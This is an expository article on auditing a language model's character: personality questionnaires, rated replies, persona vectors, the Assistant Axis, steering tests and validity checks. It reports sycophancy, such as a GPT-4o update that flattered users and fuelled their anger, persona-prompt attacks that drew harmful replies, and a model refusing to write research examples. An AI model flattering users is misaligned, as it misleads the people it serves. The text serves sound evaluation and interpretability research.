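# Activation readouts and questionnaire scores as measures of a language model's character

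## What is being measured when a model's character is audited?

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, computing each piece from everything that comes before it. Developers train these models to serve as assistants, and the assistants differ in manner, such as how terse they are or how much they flatter users. An audit of a model's character assigns numbers to these differences, usually for one trait, or lasting tendency to behave in a certain way, at a time. One auditing method, the personality questionnaire, comes from psychology. Another uses the numbers that the model computes internally while it processes text.

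Suppose a developer has just fine-tuned its assistant, training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples or rewards. It now wants to know whether the assistant has become more sycophantic, meaning readier to flatter users and agree with them at the expense of informing them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other changes. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April because the new version flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. The update had done well in the company's usual tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the behavior felt slightly off, but no pre-launch evaluation tracked sycophancy.

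A developer could get such a number by asking the assistant to respond to statements about itself and scoring its answers, which gives a self-report score. It could instead have people or another model grade the assistant's replies to ordinary messages, which gives a score for rated behavior. Or it could record the model's internal numbers during those conversations and measure how far they lie along a direction associated with sycophancy, which gives an activation readout. With any of these methods, the developer needs scores from both before and after the fine-tuning.

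### What "character" covers

Character here means a pattern of behavior that holds across situations. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) starts from psychology's definition of personality as characteristic patterns of thought, feeling and behavior. Of these, only behavior can be observed directly in a language model. None of these scores is evidence about whether a model feels anything, since an assistant can flatter users consistently whether or not it experiences anything when it does.

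Some test writers now adapt their questionnaires to language models. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items specifically for language models and phrased them as "I tend to" rather than "I feel". The prompt in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) lets the model answer "N/A" when a statement has no stable counterpart in an AI.

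A trait has to show up across situations, so one gushing reply about a bad poem is not a trait. *ActTraitBench* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) bases its tests on the psychologist Kurt Lewin's formula $B = f(P, E)$, in which behavior ($B$) depends on the person ($P$) and the environment ($E$) together. A user who begs for praise will probably get some from almost any assistant, so an auditor who wants to learn about $P$ has to hold $E$ fixed, or vary it widely and average the results.

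*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) observes that researchers have no systematic definition of sycophancy, and that they mostly measure it without human raters even though the word implies an attempt to win human approval. Much of the research counts a model as sycophantic when it gives up a correct answer to please the user. That definition works for arithmetic, but when the user wants advice about a breakup, a rater has no correct answer to check against. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the trait by how the assistant treats the user. A developer has to decide which of these two behaviors it cares about before it can learn much from a score.

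### Giving a questionnaire to a model

A questionnaire is made up of Likert items, which are statements with a graded set of answers. Serapio-García and colleagues gave models the statement "I value cooperation over competition" and asked how accurately it described them, from 1 ("very inaccurate") to 5 ("very accurate"). They determined each model's choice by ranking the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers, without having it write one. Contreras had the models write their answers. He put every item to each model 30 times, each time in a fresh conversation so that one answer could not affect the next, and used the mean as the item score. For the seven models whose probabilities were available, this mean agreed almost perfectly with a score computed from the probabilities, so the choice between the two procedures seems to matter little.

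Most of the statements come from a few inventories written for people, which measure the "Big Five" traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience. The Big Five Inventory (BFI, or BFI-44) has 44 short phrases that complete the sentence "I see myself as someone who…". The International Personality Item Pool (IPIP) is a public-domain collection of over 3,000 items and over 250 scales that has been online since 1998. Researchers build questionnaires from it, including a 50-item form and the 300-item IPIP-NEO.

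Sycophancy is not one of the Big Five traits. Agreeableness is the most obviously related trait, and *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) tested how closely the two are related by assigning models personas of varying agreeableness. In nine of 13 models, the more agreeable personas were also more sycophantic. Of the other four, one was sycophantic every time regardless of persona, and another showed a moderate relationship in the opposite direction. An agreeableness score is therefore a poor substitute for a sycophancy score, though it is useful to measure both.

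The BFI-44 has nine agreeableness items. Agreement with five of them, such as "Is helpful and unselfish with others", counts toward the trait. Agreement with the other four, such as "Starts quarrels with others", counts against it. These four are reverse-keyed, meaning the scorer replaces each answer with 6 minus the answer. The trait score is the average of the nine resulting numbers. If a model answers 5, 4, 4, 5 and 4 to the first group and 1, 2, 2 and 1 to the second, the second group becomes 5, 4, 4 and 5, and the trait score is 40/9, or about 4.4.

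Reverse keying can greatly change a model's score. A model that answers 4 to every item would score 4.0 on a scale made only of forward items, and would look agreeable. On the BFI-44, which also has reverse-keyed items, the same model scores 3.1, close to the midpoint. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave the IPIP-NEO to 56 models, and five returned the same number for every item.

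Meyer and colleagues write the answer of respondent $i$ to item $j$ as

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta_i$ the trait, $b_i$ a habit of answering high or low whatever the statement, $\varepsilon_{ij}$ noise, and $k_j$ is $+1$ for a forward item and $-1$ for a reversed one. Leaving noise aside, a respondent's forward items average $\theta_i + b_i$ and its reversed items, before any correction, average $2m - \theta_i + b_i$. The trait pushes the two averages apart and the habit moves them together. Half their difference, added to the midpoint, therefore estimates the trait. Half their sum, minus the midpoint, estimates the habit.

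This gives a simple check on any group of respondents. If they differ mainly in the trait, their forward and reversed averages should correlate negatively. A correlation runs from −1 (one score falls as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (they rise together). For neuroticism, with forward items like "I worry about things" and reversed ones like "I keep my cool", the correlation was −0.82 among 20,993 people and +0.68 among the 56 models. Over the five traits, answering habit accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models and 9–16% of the variation between people. The ten proprietary models showed less of this habit than the open ones, but still more than the average person.

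Fine-tuning may have changed how readily the developer's assistant agrees with statements in general. On a questionnaire with few reversed items, that would look just like a change in the trait.

### Rating the replies

The developer needs replies and a rubric to rate behavior. Contreras wrote 20 everyday user prompts that invite the target behaviors without requiring them, and collected five replies to each from all 25 models. Rehani and colleagues' sycophancy scale has eight statements about a conversation, each of which the rater scores from 1 to 5. Some describe sycophancy directly ("Showed excessive flattery"). Two, on whether the chatbot disagreed with the user or questioned the user's assumptions, are reverse-scored.

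Chatbots instructed to flatter scored higher on this sycophancy scale than chatbots instructed to challenge the user. This held in two samples of human raters and when three language models did the rating. However, sycophancy ratings rose with empathy ratings, which is a weakness for an audit because a chatbot that is only warm may score somewhat higher.

Using a model as the judge saves a lot of money, and researchers can check its scores against human ratings. Yang and colleagues had four people rescore 200 answers to decision scenarios. Their judge model matched the median human score exactly 64% of the time and came within one level of it 98.5% of the time. Agreement was weaker in Contreras's study, where raters judged broad qualities such as boldness from free-form replies. Human and machine ratings of the 25 models correlated at 0.51 on average.

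### Reading the activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each list then passes through a series of layers, each of which adds something to it. The lists after a given layer are the activations. The model computes them anew for every text, using its weights, the stored numbers that determine what each layer does. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the same message can produce different activations before and after fine-tuning. An activation readout relies on that difference.

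On a map, two numbers fix a town's position, and together they determine how far north-east it lies, though neither number measures that by itself. An activation has far more than two numbers, but its position along a direction can be measured in the same way. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the idea back to Word2vec, an early system that turned words into lists of numbers. Taking the list for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gave roughly the list for "queen". A trait direction is a direction along which a trait appears to vary. When researchers find it by contrasting replies that show the trait with replies that do not, they call it a persona vector. An activation's projection is how far it lies along the direction, and computing it takes one dot product.

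An auditor also chooses when to take the reading. The auditor can average activations over the whole reply or read them at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Lambert describes projections at that token as predicting how strongly the trait will show in the reply. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) records activations at the same point, after every layer, when models are given questionnaire items, so a self-report score and activation data can come from the same prompt. Both methods need white-box access, meaning access to the weights or activations as well as the replies, which a developer has for its own model.

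### Reliability and validity

Each of these procedures yields a number that may be worthless. Psychologists test for this in two stages. They check reliability, which is how consistent a measure's scores are when someone repeats or rewords it, and validity, which is whether the scores reflect the trait. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) places the two on a continuum, from agreement between very similar ways of measuring a trait (reliability) to agreement between very different ways (validity). A measure can have high reliability and low validity. For example, Contreras's questionnaire is highly reliable, but its scores barely correlate with human ratings of the same models.

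Campbell and Fiske distinguish convergent validity, which is agreement between different measures of the same trait, from discriminant validity, which is how well a measure distinguishes its trait from others. A sycophancy score that rises whenever the assistant is friendly has poor discriminant validity, even if it closely tracks other sycophancy scores.

Agreement between two methods is stronger evidence of validity when the methods differ more. Serapio-García and colleagues counted the correlation between IPIP-NEO and BFI scores as convergent validity. Both are self-report questionnaires that the same model answers in the same way, so by Campbell and Fiske's standard the correlation is closer to evidence of reliability than of validity. For example, a tendency to agree with questionnaire items could raise both scores.

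Correlations also need many cases, and comparing one assistant before and after fine-tuning gives only two. In this example, the developer therefore has 60 fine-tuned versions of its assistant and scores each for sycophancy and agreeableness, both by questionnaire and by activation readout. The correlations below are invented.

| | Sycophancy, self-report | Agreeableness, self-report | Sycophancy, readout | Agreeableness, readout |
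|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, self-report | (.90) | | | |
| Agreeableness, self-report | .65 | (.88) | | |
| Sycophancy, readout | .45 | .30 | (.92) | |
| Agreeableness, readout | .25 | .50 | .60 | (.91) |

The reliabilities, shown in parentheses, are all high. The two methods correlate at .45 on sycophancy and .50 on agreeableness, well above zero, so there is some convergent validity. Both correlations also exceed those between measures that share neither trait nor method, which are .30 and .25. Campbell and Fiske thought this second requirement almost too obvious to state, but found that published tests often failed it.

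They further require that two measures of one trait agree better than measures of two traits that merely share a method. Here the table fails. Self-reported sycophancy correlates at .65 with self-reported agreeableness and at only .45 with sycophancy as read from the activations. Perhaps the two traits really do go together. But if that were the whole explanation, they should go together about as strongly across methods, where the correlations are only .30 and .25. Campbell and Fiske would put the gap down to the method: something about answering a questionnaire, whatever the statement, is raising both self-report scores. (They add a fourth requirement, that the traits relate to one another in the same pattern under every method, which needs at least three traits.)

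Real tables can look much worse. In one from the 1930s that Campbell and Fiske reprint, schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy and honesty correlated at .74, while their ratings of courtesy correlated at .13 with courtesy scores on a word-association test. Someone who saw only the ratings would have missed this weak agreement between methods and thought the measurement was going well.

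*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) ran the same checks on language models playing assigned personas, in 360 tests covering six narrow traits. Agreement between methods on the same trait was above zero in 99% of the tests. It was higher than the correlations between different traits measured by different methods in 79%, and higher than those between different traits measured by the same method in 71%. About a third of the tests failed at least one requirement, even though a persona written into the prompt is probably easy to measure, since every method has the same explicit description to recover. Respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every time, while creative imagination and intellectual curiosity passed the two discriminant checks only about 30–65% of the time.

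## How is a trait score read from a model's activations?

To measure sycophancy from its assistant's activations, the developer first needs a direction that represents the trait. The standard method comes from Chen and colleagues, who introduced persona vectors in 2025, and other researchers have since used it on a range of models with small changes. It starts from a short description of the trait and produces one direction for each layer of the model. Researchers can also fit a direction to a model's questionnaire scores. Once the developer has a direction, scoring a reply takes one line of arithmetic.

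### Collecting the replies

The description of a trait determines which replies count as showing it. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) described altruistic replies as ones that stress helping other people, often with some sacrifice by the speaker and nothing expected in return. A capable language model then uses the description to write contrastive persona prompts, which are paired instructions that tell the target model to show the trait or its opposite. These usually go into the system prompt, the text that sets up an assistant before the user's first message. In *Persona Matters*, Wu and Henriksson (2026) used a sycophancy prompt that tells the model to agree with users and "tell them what they want to hear", even if accuracy suffers, and an opposite prompt that tells it to be candid. They used five wordings of each instruction so that the result would not depend on a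 single phrasing. The choice of model to write the prompts seems to matter less, since larger models helped only a little in *PERSONA* (2026).

The target model then answers the same questions under both kinds of prompt. The questions have to be ones whose answers the trait could affect. A sycophantic assistant and a candid one would give much the same answer about the boiling point of water. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) included a question about finding a neighbor's lost wallet full of cash to draw out "evil", which in this research means a wish to harm or manipulate people. Researchers typically use 20 to 50 questions per trait. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) used five pairs of prompts and 40 questions, which produced 400 replies for each trait.

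Models do not always follow the instruction, so a judge model scores each reply for the trait from 0 to 100. Sun and Zhang kept a pair of replies only if the one meant to show the trait scored at least 50 and the other scored less. Some researchers also discard incoherent replies, which matters most with weak models. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors from unfinished versions of a model, and the earliest versions produced nothing usable.

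A well-trained model can fail at the same step because it refuses to write the examples. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b refused to write the positive examples when its system prompt contained the word "evil", so Zeng and colleagues had no positive examples to average. They instead extracted a vector from a fine-tuned variant of the model, and it worked when they transferred it back to the original. A failed extraction is therefore poor evidence that a model has no direction for the trait.

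### From replies to a score

The usual procedure averages the model's activations over the tokens of each reply, separately for each layer. *SYNC* (2026) gives the reason: a persona belongs to a response as a whole, so no single token carries it. Each reply is now one list of numbers per layer. The persona vector is the difference between the averages of the two groups of replies, a calculation known as the difference of means:

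$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|S^+|}\sum_{i \in S^+} \bar a_\ell^{(i)} \;-\; \frac{1}{|S^-|}\sum_{j \in S^-} \bar a_\ell^{(j)}$$

Here $S^+$ is the set of replies that show the trait, $S^-$ is the set that do not, and $\bar a_\ell^{(i)}$ is the average activation of reply $i$ at layer $\ell$. The subtraction removes what the two groups share, such as the topics of the questions, but keeps every difference between them, including differences of style unrelated to the trait.

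The score of a new reply with average activation $a$ is its projection onto that vector:

$$s = \frac{a \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The dot product $a \cdot v$ multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and $\lVert v \rVert$ is the length of $v$.

Suppose a model's activations were just three numbers, averaging (4, 5, 1) over replies that show the trait and (1, 1, 1) over replies that don't. The difference is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5. Dividing by 5 gives the unit direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1. A new reply with activations (2, 1, 5) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 5 = 2.0.

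The reply's third number is by far its largest, but the score would still be 2.0 if that number were 500. The two groups of replies had the same average there, so the direction gives it no weight. A real model has thousands of numbers per activation, and most of what an activation encodes should likewise have no effect on the score.

A score of 2.0 means little by itself. Along this direction, replies with the trait average 6.4 and replies without it average 1.4, so the new reply is near the bottom of the range. Zero is not a neutral point, and a positive score does not mean the trait is present. Some researchers therefore report where a score falls between two such reference points, as *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) does.

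### Variations on the recipe

Every layer has its own persona vector, so the auditor has to choose a layer. Lambert describes choosing the one where steering has the strongest effect. Wu and Henriksson took a layer near the middle of each model and used it for every trait. In an earlier study, *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) wrote system prompts that called for a trait at levels from 1 to 5, and chose the layer whose projections best followed those levels.

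For an audit, it makes more sense to choose a layer by how well its readings fit known trait levels than by how well it steers the model. The best layers for reading and steering can differ, as *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) found in models that handle several media. Its explanation is that reading works best once the information is fully formed, while steering usually works best somewhat earlier, before the next token is fixed.

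In the 2025 study, the requested levels accounted for 90% of the variation in scores for the best-fitting trait, a little over half for sycophancy and 34% for hallucination (making things up). In the 2026 study, which used a larger model and ten levels, the figure was at least 90% for all six traits, including sycophancy. These figures show how well a readout follows the instructions in a system prompt. The developer's assistant may be a harder test, because it may have become sycophantic through fine-tuning, with no instruction in the prompt for the readout to detect.

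Sun and Zhang averaged activations over the reply, both to build the vector and to take a reading. Karny and colleagues took their readings at the last token of the system prompt in 2025 and of the user's message in 2026. They argue that this token best represents the model's state just before it responds. Reading there also lets a display update before the reply begins. But the vector comes from averages over replies, so this method assumes that the trait has about the same direction at the end of a prompt, which might not be true. It may also miss an assistant that starts its answer candidly but gives in halfway through.

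Most of these studies contrast the trait with its opposite. *BILLY* (2025) instead contrasts the persona with a plain "You are a helpful assistant." The choice of contrast would not matter much if the trait, the neutral state and the opposite lay on one straight line, but they may not. Sun and Zhang found that replies written under selfish instructions projected about the same on the altruism vector as replies written with no instruction. They suggest that either the model is selfish by default or selfishness lies along some other direction. In the second case, a low altruism score would not show that a model is selfish.

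Some traits come closer to having true opposites. *PERSONA* extracted separate vectors for the two ends of each Big Five trait, and according to Lambert, the vectors for "outgoing" and "solitary" had a cosine similarity of −0.84. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

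Finally, researchers scale the projection in different ways. Sun and Zhang used the raw dot product, which is 10 for the reply in the example. Karny and colleagues divided it by the vector's length in 2025, which gives 2.0. In 2026 they divided by the squared length, which gives 0.4 and expresses the score as a multiple of the persona vector. For a single trait and a fixed vector, all three methods put replies in the same order. But the choice of method can change whether an assistant scores higher on sycophancy than on toxicity, because one trait's vector may be much longer than another's. Dividing by length did not fully solve this problem in the 2025 study, so the team rescaled each trait by the most extreme scores they could produce with prompts written for that purpose.

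Cosine similarity is a riskier score because it also divides by the length of the reply's activation. The score would then depend on the third number again, and a larger third number would lower the cosine even if the trait hadn't changed.

### The steering test

Any two groups of replies have a difference of means, even if someone sorts them into groups by tossing a coin. To find out whether a direction has any influence on behavior, researchers steer with it. They add a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model is writing:

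$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha\, v_\ell$$

where $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. They repeat this at several strengths and check whether the trait becomes more pronounced in the replies as $\alpha$ rises.

Sun and Zhang tested steering with their altruism vector in the Dictator Game, in which a player receives $100 and decides how much to give to someone else. The model gave away $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with it. Steering in the opposite direction had weaker effects, and when it was strong enough, the model became slightly more generous again.

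The test needs a comparison with random directions, since any large enough change to a model's activations will alter its behavior. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, steered three models toward admitting that they did not know an answer. On questions the models had got wrong and were unsure about, abstentions rose by 18 to 44 percentage points. Steering along a random direction with the same effect on unrelated text raised them by 1 to 9 points.

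A weak steering result is harder to interpret. Zeng and colleagues tested 53 traits in two models and found that steering barely changed traits the models already showed strongly. For nine traits of a good AI agent, such as resourcefulness, the average gain was 3.8 points out of 100 in one model and 2.4 in the other. For general traits, such as sycophancy and sarcasm, the average gains were 21 and 11 points. A model that already scores near 100 on a trait has little room to rise, so the direction may still represent the trait correctly.

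A strong steering result shows that pushing the model along the direction changes its behavior. But for a readout, activations have to lie further along the direction when the trait is stronger, and other things should not move them much along it. Suppose that the later layers of the three-number model ignore the third number. Adding (3, 4, 5) then has the same effect on its replies as adding (3, 4, 0), so both vectors do equally well in the steering test. However, they give very different readings of the reply at (2, 1, 5). Along (3, 4, 5), it scores about 4.9, nearly as high as the average reply with the trait, which scores 5.2. Along (3, 4, 0), it was close to the average reply without the trait.

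Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove that this kind of ambiguity is general, at least for small pushes. Let the matrix $J$ describe how small changes in the activation change the model's output. If $v_0$ is a direction that the output ignores, so that $Jv_0 = 0$, then

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv,$$

and $v$ and $v + v_0$ steer identically. The projections differ by $a \cdot v_0$, which can be large. Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared persona vectors with vectors from a different method, for five traits in two models. The pairs had cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32, yet steering with either one gave similar results. That could also happen if neither vector did much, so the proof is the stronger part of their case. Moskvoretskii and colleagues add a more concrete example: vectors from very early in training, with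 a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the final ones, still steered the finished model.

Sadeghi and Becker measured both reading and steering for truthfulness and for positive or negative sentiment. They scored each readout by the chance that it ranks a random text with the property above a random text without it, where guessing would get 50%. The difference of means got 60–89%, and the best direction they found got 96–98%. But steering for truthfulness with the best reading direction had only 21–64% of the effect of steering with the difference of means.

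This is because a good readout has to discount numbers that vary a lot for other reasons. Suppose that, within each group of replies, the first number in the example has a variance of 1, the second has a variance of 16, and the two vary independently. The group averages are then about 1.5 standard deviations apart along (3, 4, 0). Dividing each difference by the variance of that number gives the direction (3, 0.25, 0), along which the averages are 3.2 standard deviations apart. Sadeghi and Becker's best readouts use a more conservative version of this correction. The standard persona-vector recipe doesn't correct for variance, so it is better suited to steering than to measurement. Truthfulness and sentiment are not character traits, though, so it is unknown how much accuracy a sycophancy readout loses without the correction.

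A direction can detect a property perfectly and still fail to steer it. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked a small model about real and invented things, such as the capital of a country that does not exist. The difference of means separated the two perfectly, but steering with it led the model to make up more answers. A different direction produced refusals but was a weak detector. For the format of the model's output, a single direction worked for both detection and steering. An auditor cannot assume either outcome and has to check the readout against examples whose trait level is known from another source.

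Even the steering result depends on whether the trait is measured in the model's words or its choices. When Sun and Zhang steered toward forgiveness, the judge model rated the replies as more forgiving, but in several of the games the model's choices became less forgiving. It talked about rebuilding trust while sending the other player less money.

### The Assistant Axis

A persona vector covers one trait chosen in advance. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) uses the same arithmetic to measure something broader, how far a model has moved from the assistant character its developer trained it to play. Three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) played 275 roles, including consultant, jester and ghost. Five system prompts and 240 questions gave 1,200 replies per role. A judge model removed the replies in which the model had not taken on the role, and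 the average activation over the rest became that role's vector. For comparison, each model also answered the same questions without an assigned role, with either no system prompt or a bland one.

The Assistant Axis is the difference between the average activation of the default assistant and the average of the role vectors:

$$v_{\text{axis}} = \bar h_{\text{assistant}} - \bar h_{\text{roles}}$$

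A high projection means that the model is close to its usual character. Lu and colleagues had reason to expect such an axis because the role vectors varied most along much the same direction in all three models. Bards and ghosts were toward one end, evaluators and consultants were toward the other, and the default assistant was almost at the consultants' end.

The axis also passes the steering test. When Lu and colleagues pushed Qwen away from the assistant end and told it to be an economist, it stopped describing itself as a language model and said it was born in São Paulo. Pushing the models toward the assistant end reduced harmful replies to prompts that assign a villainous persona. Many directions can pass this test, so *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar axis but treats it only as a measurement scale and does not claim it is the one true direction.

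Lu and colleagues then used the axis as a readout during conversations with simulated users. The models stayed near the assistant end when the user wanted help with code or writing, but drifted away when the user described emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature. The latest user message predicted the model's position well, so a reading partly reflects what the user has just said. These conversations had at most 15 turns. *ContextEcho* (2026), which judged persona from behavior instead of activations, found substantial drift in some of the 23 models it tested during much longer coding sessions.

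A model's position on the axis gives some warning of harmful behavior. In one experiment, models first answered a harmless question in a given role and then received a harmful request. The further the first answer lay from the assistant end, the more often they complied, with a correlation of magnitude 0.39 to 0.52. The correlation is only moderate partly because the axis measures distance from the assistant, not which character the model has adopted instead. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant end, but the demon gave more harmful replies. The axis might also miss the developer's problem, because if fine-tuning has made flattery part of the default character, an assistant can flatter users without moving away from the assistant end.

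Lu and colleagues also developed activation capping, which raises the projection on the axis to a set minimum whenever it falls below that level. Capping cut harmful replies to persona-based attacks by nearly 60% without hurting performance on their ability tests. It was much less effective in *Social Priors* (2026), where four fine-tuned versions of Qwen had all moved away from the assistant end, the antisocial one furthest. Capping moved them back along the axis but hardly changed the behavior that the training had produced.

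## Should a trait direction come from persona prompts or questionnaire items?

The persona-vector method sorts replies into two groups and ignores how strongly each reply shows the trait. Questionnaires give graded scores, so researchers can instead have a model play characters with many different scores and fit a direction to those scores by regression. The drawback is that the fitted direction depends on the model's own answers to the questionnaire. Persona vectors depend instead on how the model acts when told to play a part, which may not be how it behaves otherwise.

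### Fitting a direction to scores

Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, fitted directions for the Big Five, with emotional stability in place of neuroticism. Surveying hundreds of people would have taken too many resources, so they had the open model Llama 3.3 70B play 406 fictional characters, such as Ophelia and Homer Simpson. The model rated each character's agreement with the 50 statements of a short IPIP questionnaire, ten for each trait, and briefly explained every answer in character.

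The answers gave the trait scores, and the explanations served as descriptions of the characters. Frising and Balcells then told Llama to respond consistently with a description and asked it ten everyday questions. Some left a lot of room for personality ("Describe a time when you had to make a difficult decision") and others left almost none ("What are the three primary colors?"). They recorded the activations at every layer, averaged them over all characters with the same score on a trait, and fitted

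$$s_i = w \cdot a_i + c + \varepsilon_i$$

where $s_i$ is a trait score, $a_i$ the average activation of the characters with that score, $c$ a constant and $\varepsilon_i$ the error. Least squares chooses the $w$ and $c$ that make the squared errors as small as possible, and $w$ is the trait direction. For a new reply, $w \cdot a + c$ is a predicted questionnaire score, so the reading comes in units that already mean something.

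A good fit is no evidence that $w$ represents the trait, because many different directions can fit the scores perfectly. Ten answers on a five-point scale have only 41 possible totals, and characters with the same total were averaged together, so each fit had at most 41 data points, while $w$ has thousands of adjustable numbers. With enough data, regression corrects for variance, which the persona-vector recipe does not. But the averaging removed much of the unrelated variation beforehand, so the fit had little information about which variation to discount.

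Frising and Balcells found better evidence by testing the directions on adjectives. They prompted the model to answer in keeping with adjectives associated with high or low scores on a trait, then projected the activation at the last token of the prompt onto each direction. The projections for high and low adjectives separated cleanly, most clearly in the middle to late layers. Frising and Balcells had not used these prompts to fit the directions, so the directions had picked up more than the wording of 50 statements.

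The five directions also overlapped little with one another, while directions for the same trait from different token positions were reasonably similar. The low overlap is weaker evidence of discriminant validity than it looks, because random directions in so large a space are also nearly perpendicular, and perpendicular directions can still give correlated readings. If agreeable characters also tend to be conscientious, directions that predict those two scores well will give correlated readings.

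Steering worked in a forced-choice task where the model had to pick the five statements that suited it best from five extraverted and five introverted ones. As the steering strength changed, its picks moved from one set to the other. This worked reliably only for directions fitted to activations averaged over the prompt. Directions fitted at the last token had separated the adjectives, but they never completely reversed the model's picks. About half of the statements came from the questionnaire that had supplied the scores. Steering had no visible effect when the prompt also described an extraverted character.

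Frising and Balcells saw little change in open-ended writing. They judged this by reading samples, without scoring them. They suggest that personality may be hard to see in such texts, or that the scenario may override the steering.

### Scores that come from the model itself

When a direction is fitted to a questionnaire's scores, its later agreement with the questionnaire shows very little. Campbell and Fiske's convergent validity requires agreement between two different methods, and here one is largely derived from the other. Even the activations come from text that the model wrote to justify its questionnaire answers.

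Whatever distorts the questionnaire scores can also end up in the trait direction. Llama, playing Tony Soprano, answered "Disagree" to eight of the ten agreeableness statements. It denied feeling little concern for others but also denied sympathizing with their feelings. On a scale from 1 to 5, its answers to the six forward items average 2.3, which looks disagreeable. Its answers to the four reversed items average 3.25 after reversal, which is slightly agreeable. The trait score of 2.7 combines the two.

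A habit of agreeing with statements would distort scores on some traits more than others. Of the questionnaire's ten items per trait, five are reversed for extraversion, three for openness and eight for emotional stability. If one character answers every statement half a point higher than another, regardless of content, it will score 0.2 higher on openness and 0.3 lower on emotional stability, and the regression will fit both differences as if they were real. If all the characters shared the habit equally, the constant $c$ would absorb it. Meyer and colleagues found large differences in this habit between models, but it may well stay the same across characters played by a single model.

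Frising and Balcells checked that their characters' scores fell within the range found among 300,000 people who took the same test. This rules out absurd scores, but a score within that range can still be wrong for the character.

Human ratings of the characters would be a better check, and they are available because the characters came from an online quiz whose visitors also rate fictional characters on hundreds of traits. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, used 77.4 million of these ratings to test directions in a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B. They built directions for 385 traits, such as joyful versus miserable, from persona prompts. For every pair of traits, they compared the correlation between the two traits' human ratings across characters with the similarity of the model's two directions. Over all pairs, the two measures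 correlated at 0.77.

Some of this agreement may come from the prompts, which named the characters that people had rated highest or lowest on the trait. On a common set of 220 traits, the correlation was 0.775 when the prompts named characters and 0.635 when they named only the trait. The lower correlation is still substantial, and it does not depend on the model's self-reports. An auditor could remove the circularity entirely by fitting the regression to the human ratings.

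### Acted extremes

Persona prompts avoid the questionnaire, but they produce replies in which the model is playing a role. For "evil", one instruction that Moskvoretskii and colleagues used describes a man called Alex who "operates with a chillingly clear intent: to cause harm", while its opposite describes an Alex devoted to human wellbeing. Geng and colleagues computed their directions only from replies that a judge model scored above 70 or below 30 out of 100, which makes the contrast starker. An assistant that became malicious through training might give subtly bad advice without ever sounding openly evil.

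Both groups of replies follow an instruction, so the effect of obedience should cancel out in the subtraction. But the two instructions may require different amounts of acting. An assistant hardly has to act to be ethical, but it has to leave its usual character to be a villain. An "evil" vector may therefore partly measure how far the model has moved from its usual character. If so, it would read high when the model writes a harmless villain for a novelist and low when an assistant harms users in its ordinary voice.

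*Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* raises a similar objection to questionnaires, that they confuse "performative personas with intrinsic dispositions". But the two reference points of the paper's own scale are prompted personas, so they are performances too. The method also cuts off any value beyond either point, so a model can never score as more extreme than the personas it was prompted to play.

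Regression on questionnaire scores does not solve this problem. Llama was playing Tony Soprano both when it answered the questionnaire and when Frising and Balcells recorded its activations. Their scores are graded, but they still measure a performance. To avoid the objection, researchers need differences in behavior that nobody asked the model to produce.

### Comparing recipes for one trait

No published study appears to compare a persona vector with a questionnaire-fitted direction for the same trait. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. They built directions for risk-taking in four small open models using nine methods, none of which was regression on questionnaire scores. Five of the methods used descriptions of a person, including a version of the persona-vector method.

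The acting is easy to see in the replies used to build that persona vector. Asked about a free afternoon, one model with a risk-seeking persona said it would go to a casino or an online sportsbook. Another replied that as an AI it had no free time, and described a bold human's afternoon instead. Kocielnik and colleagues kept such replies and used questions written for the Big Five, so their version of the method was rougher than usual.

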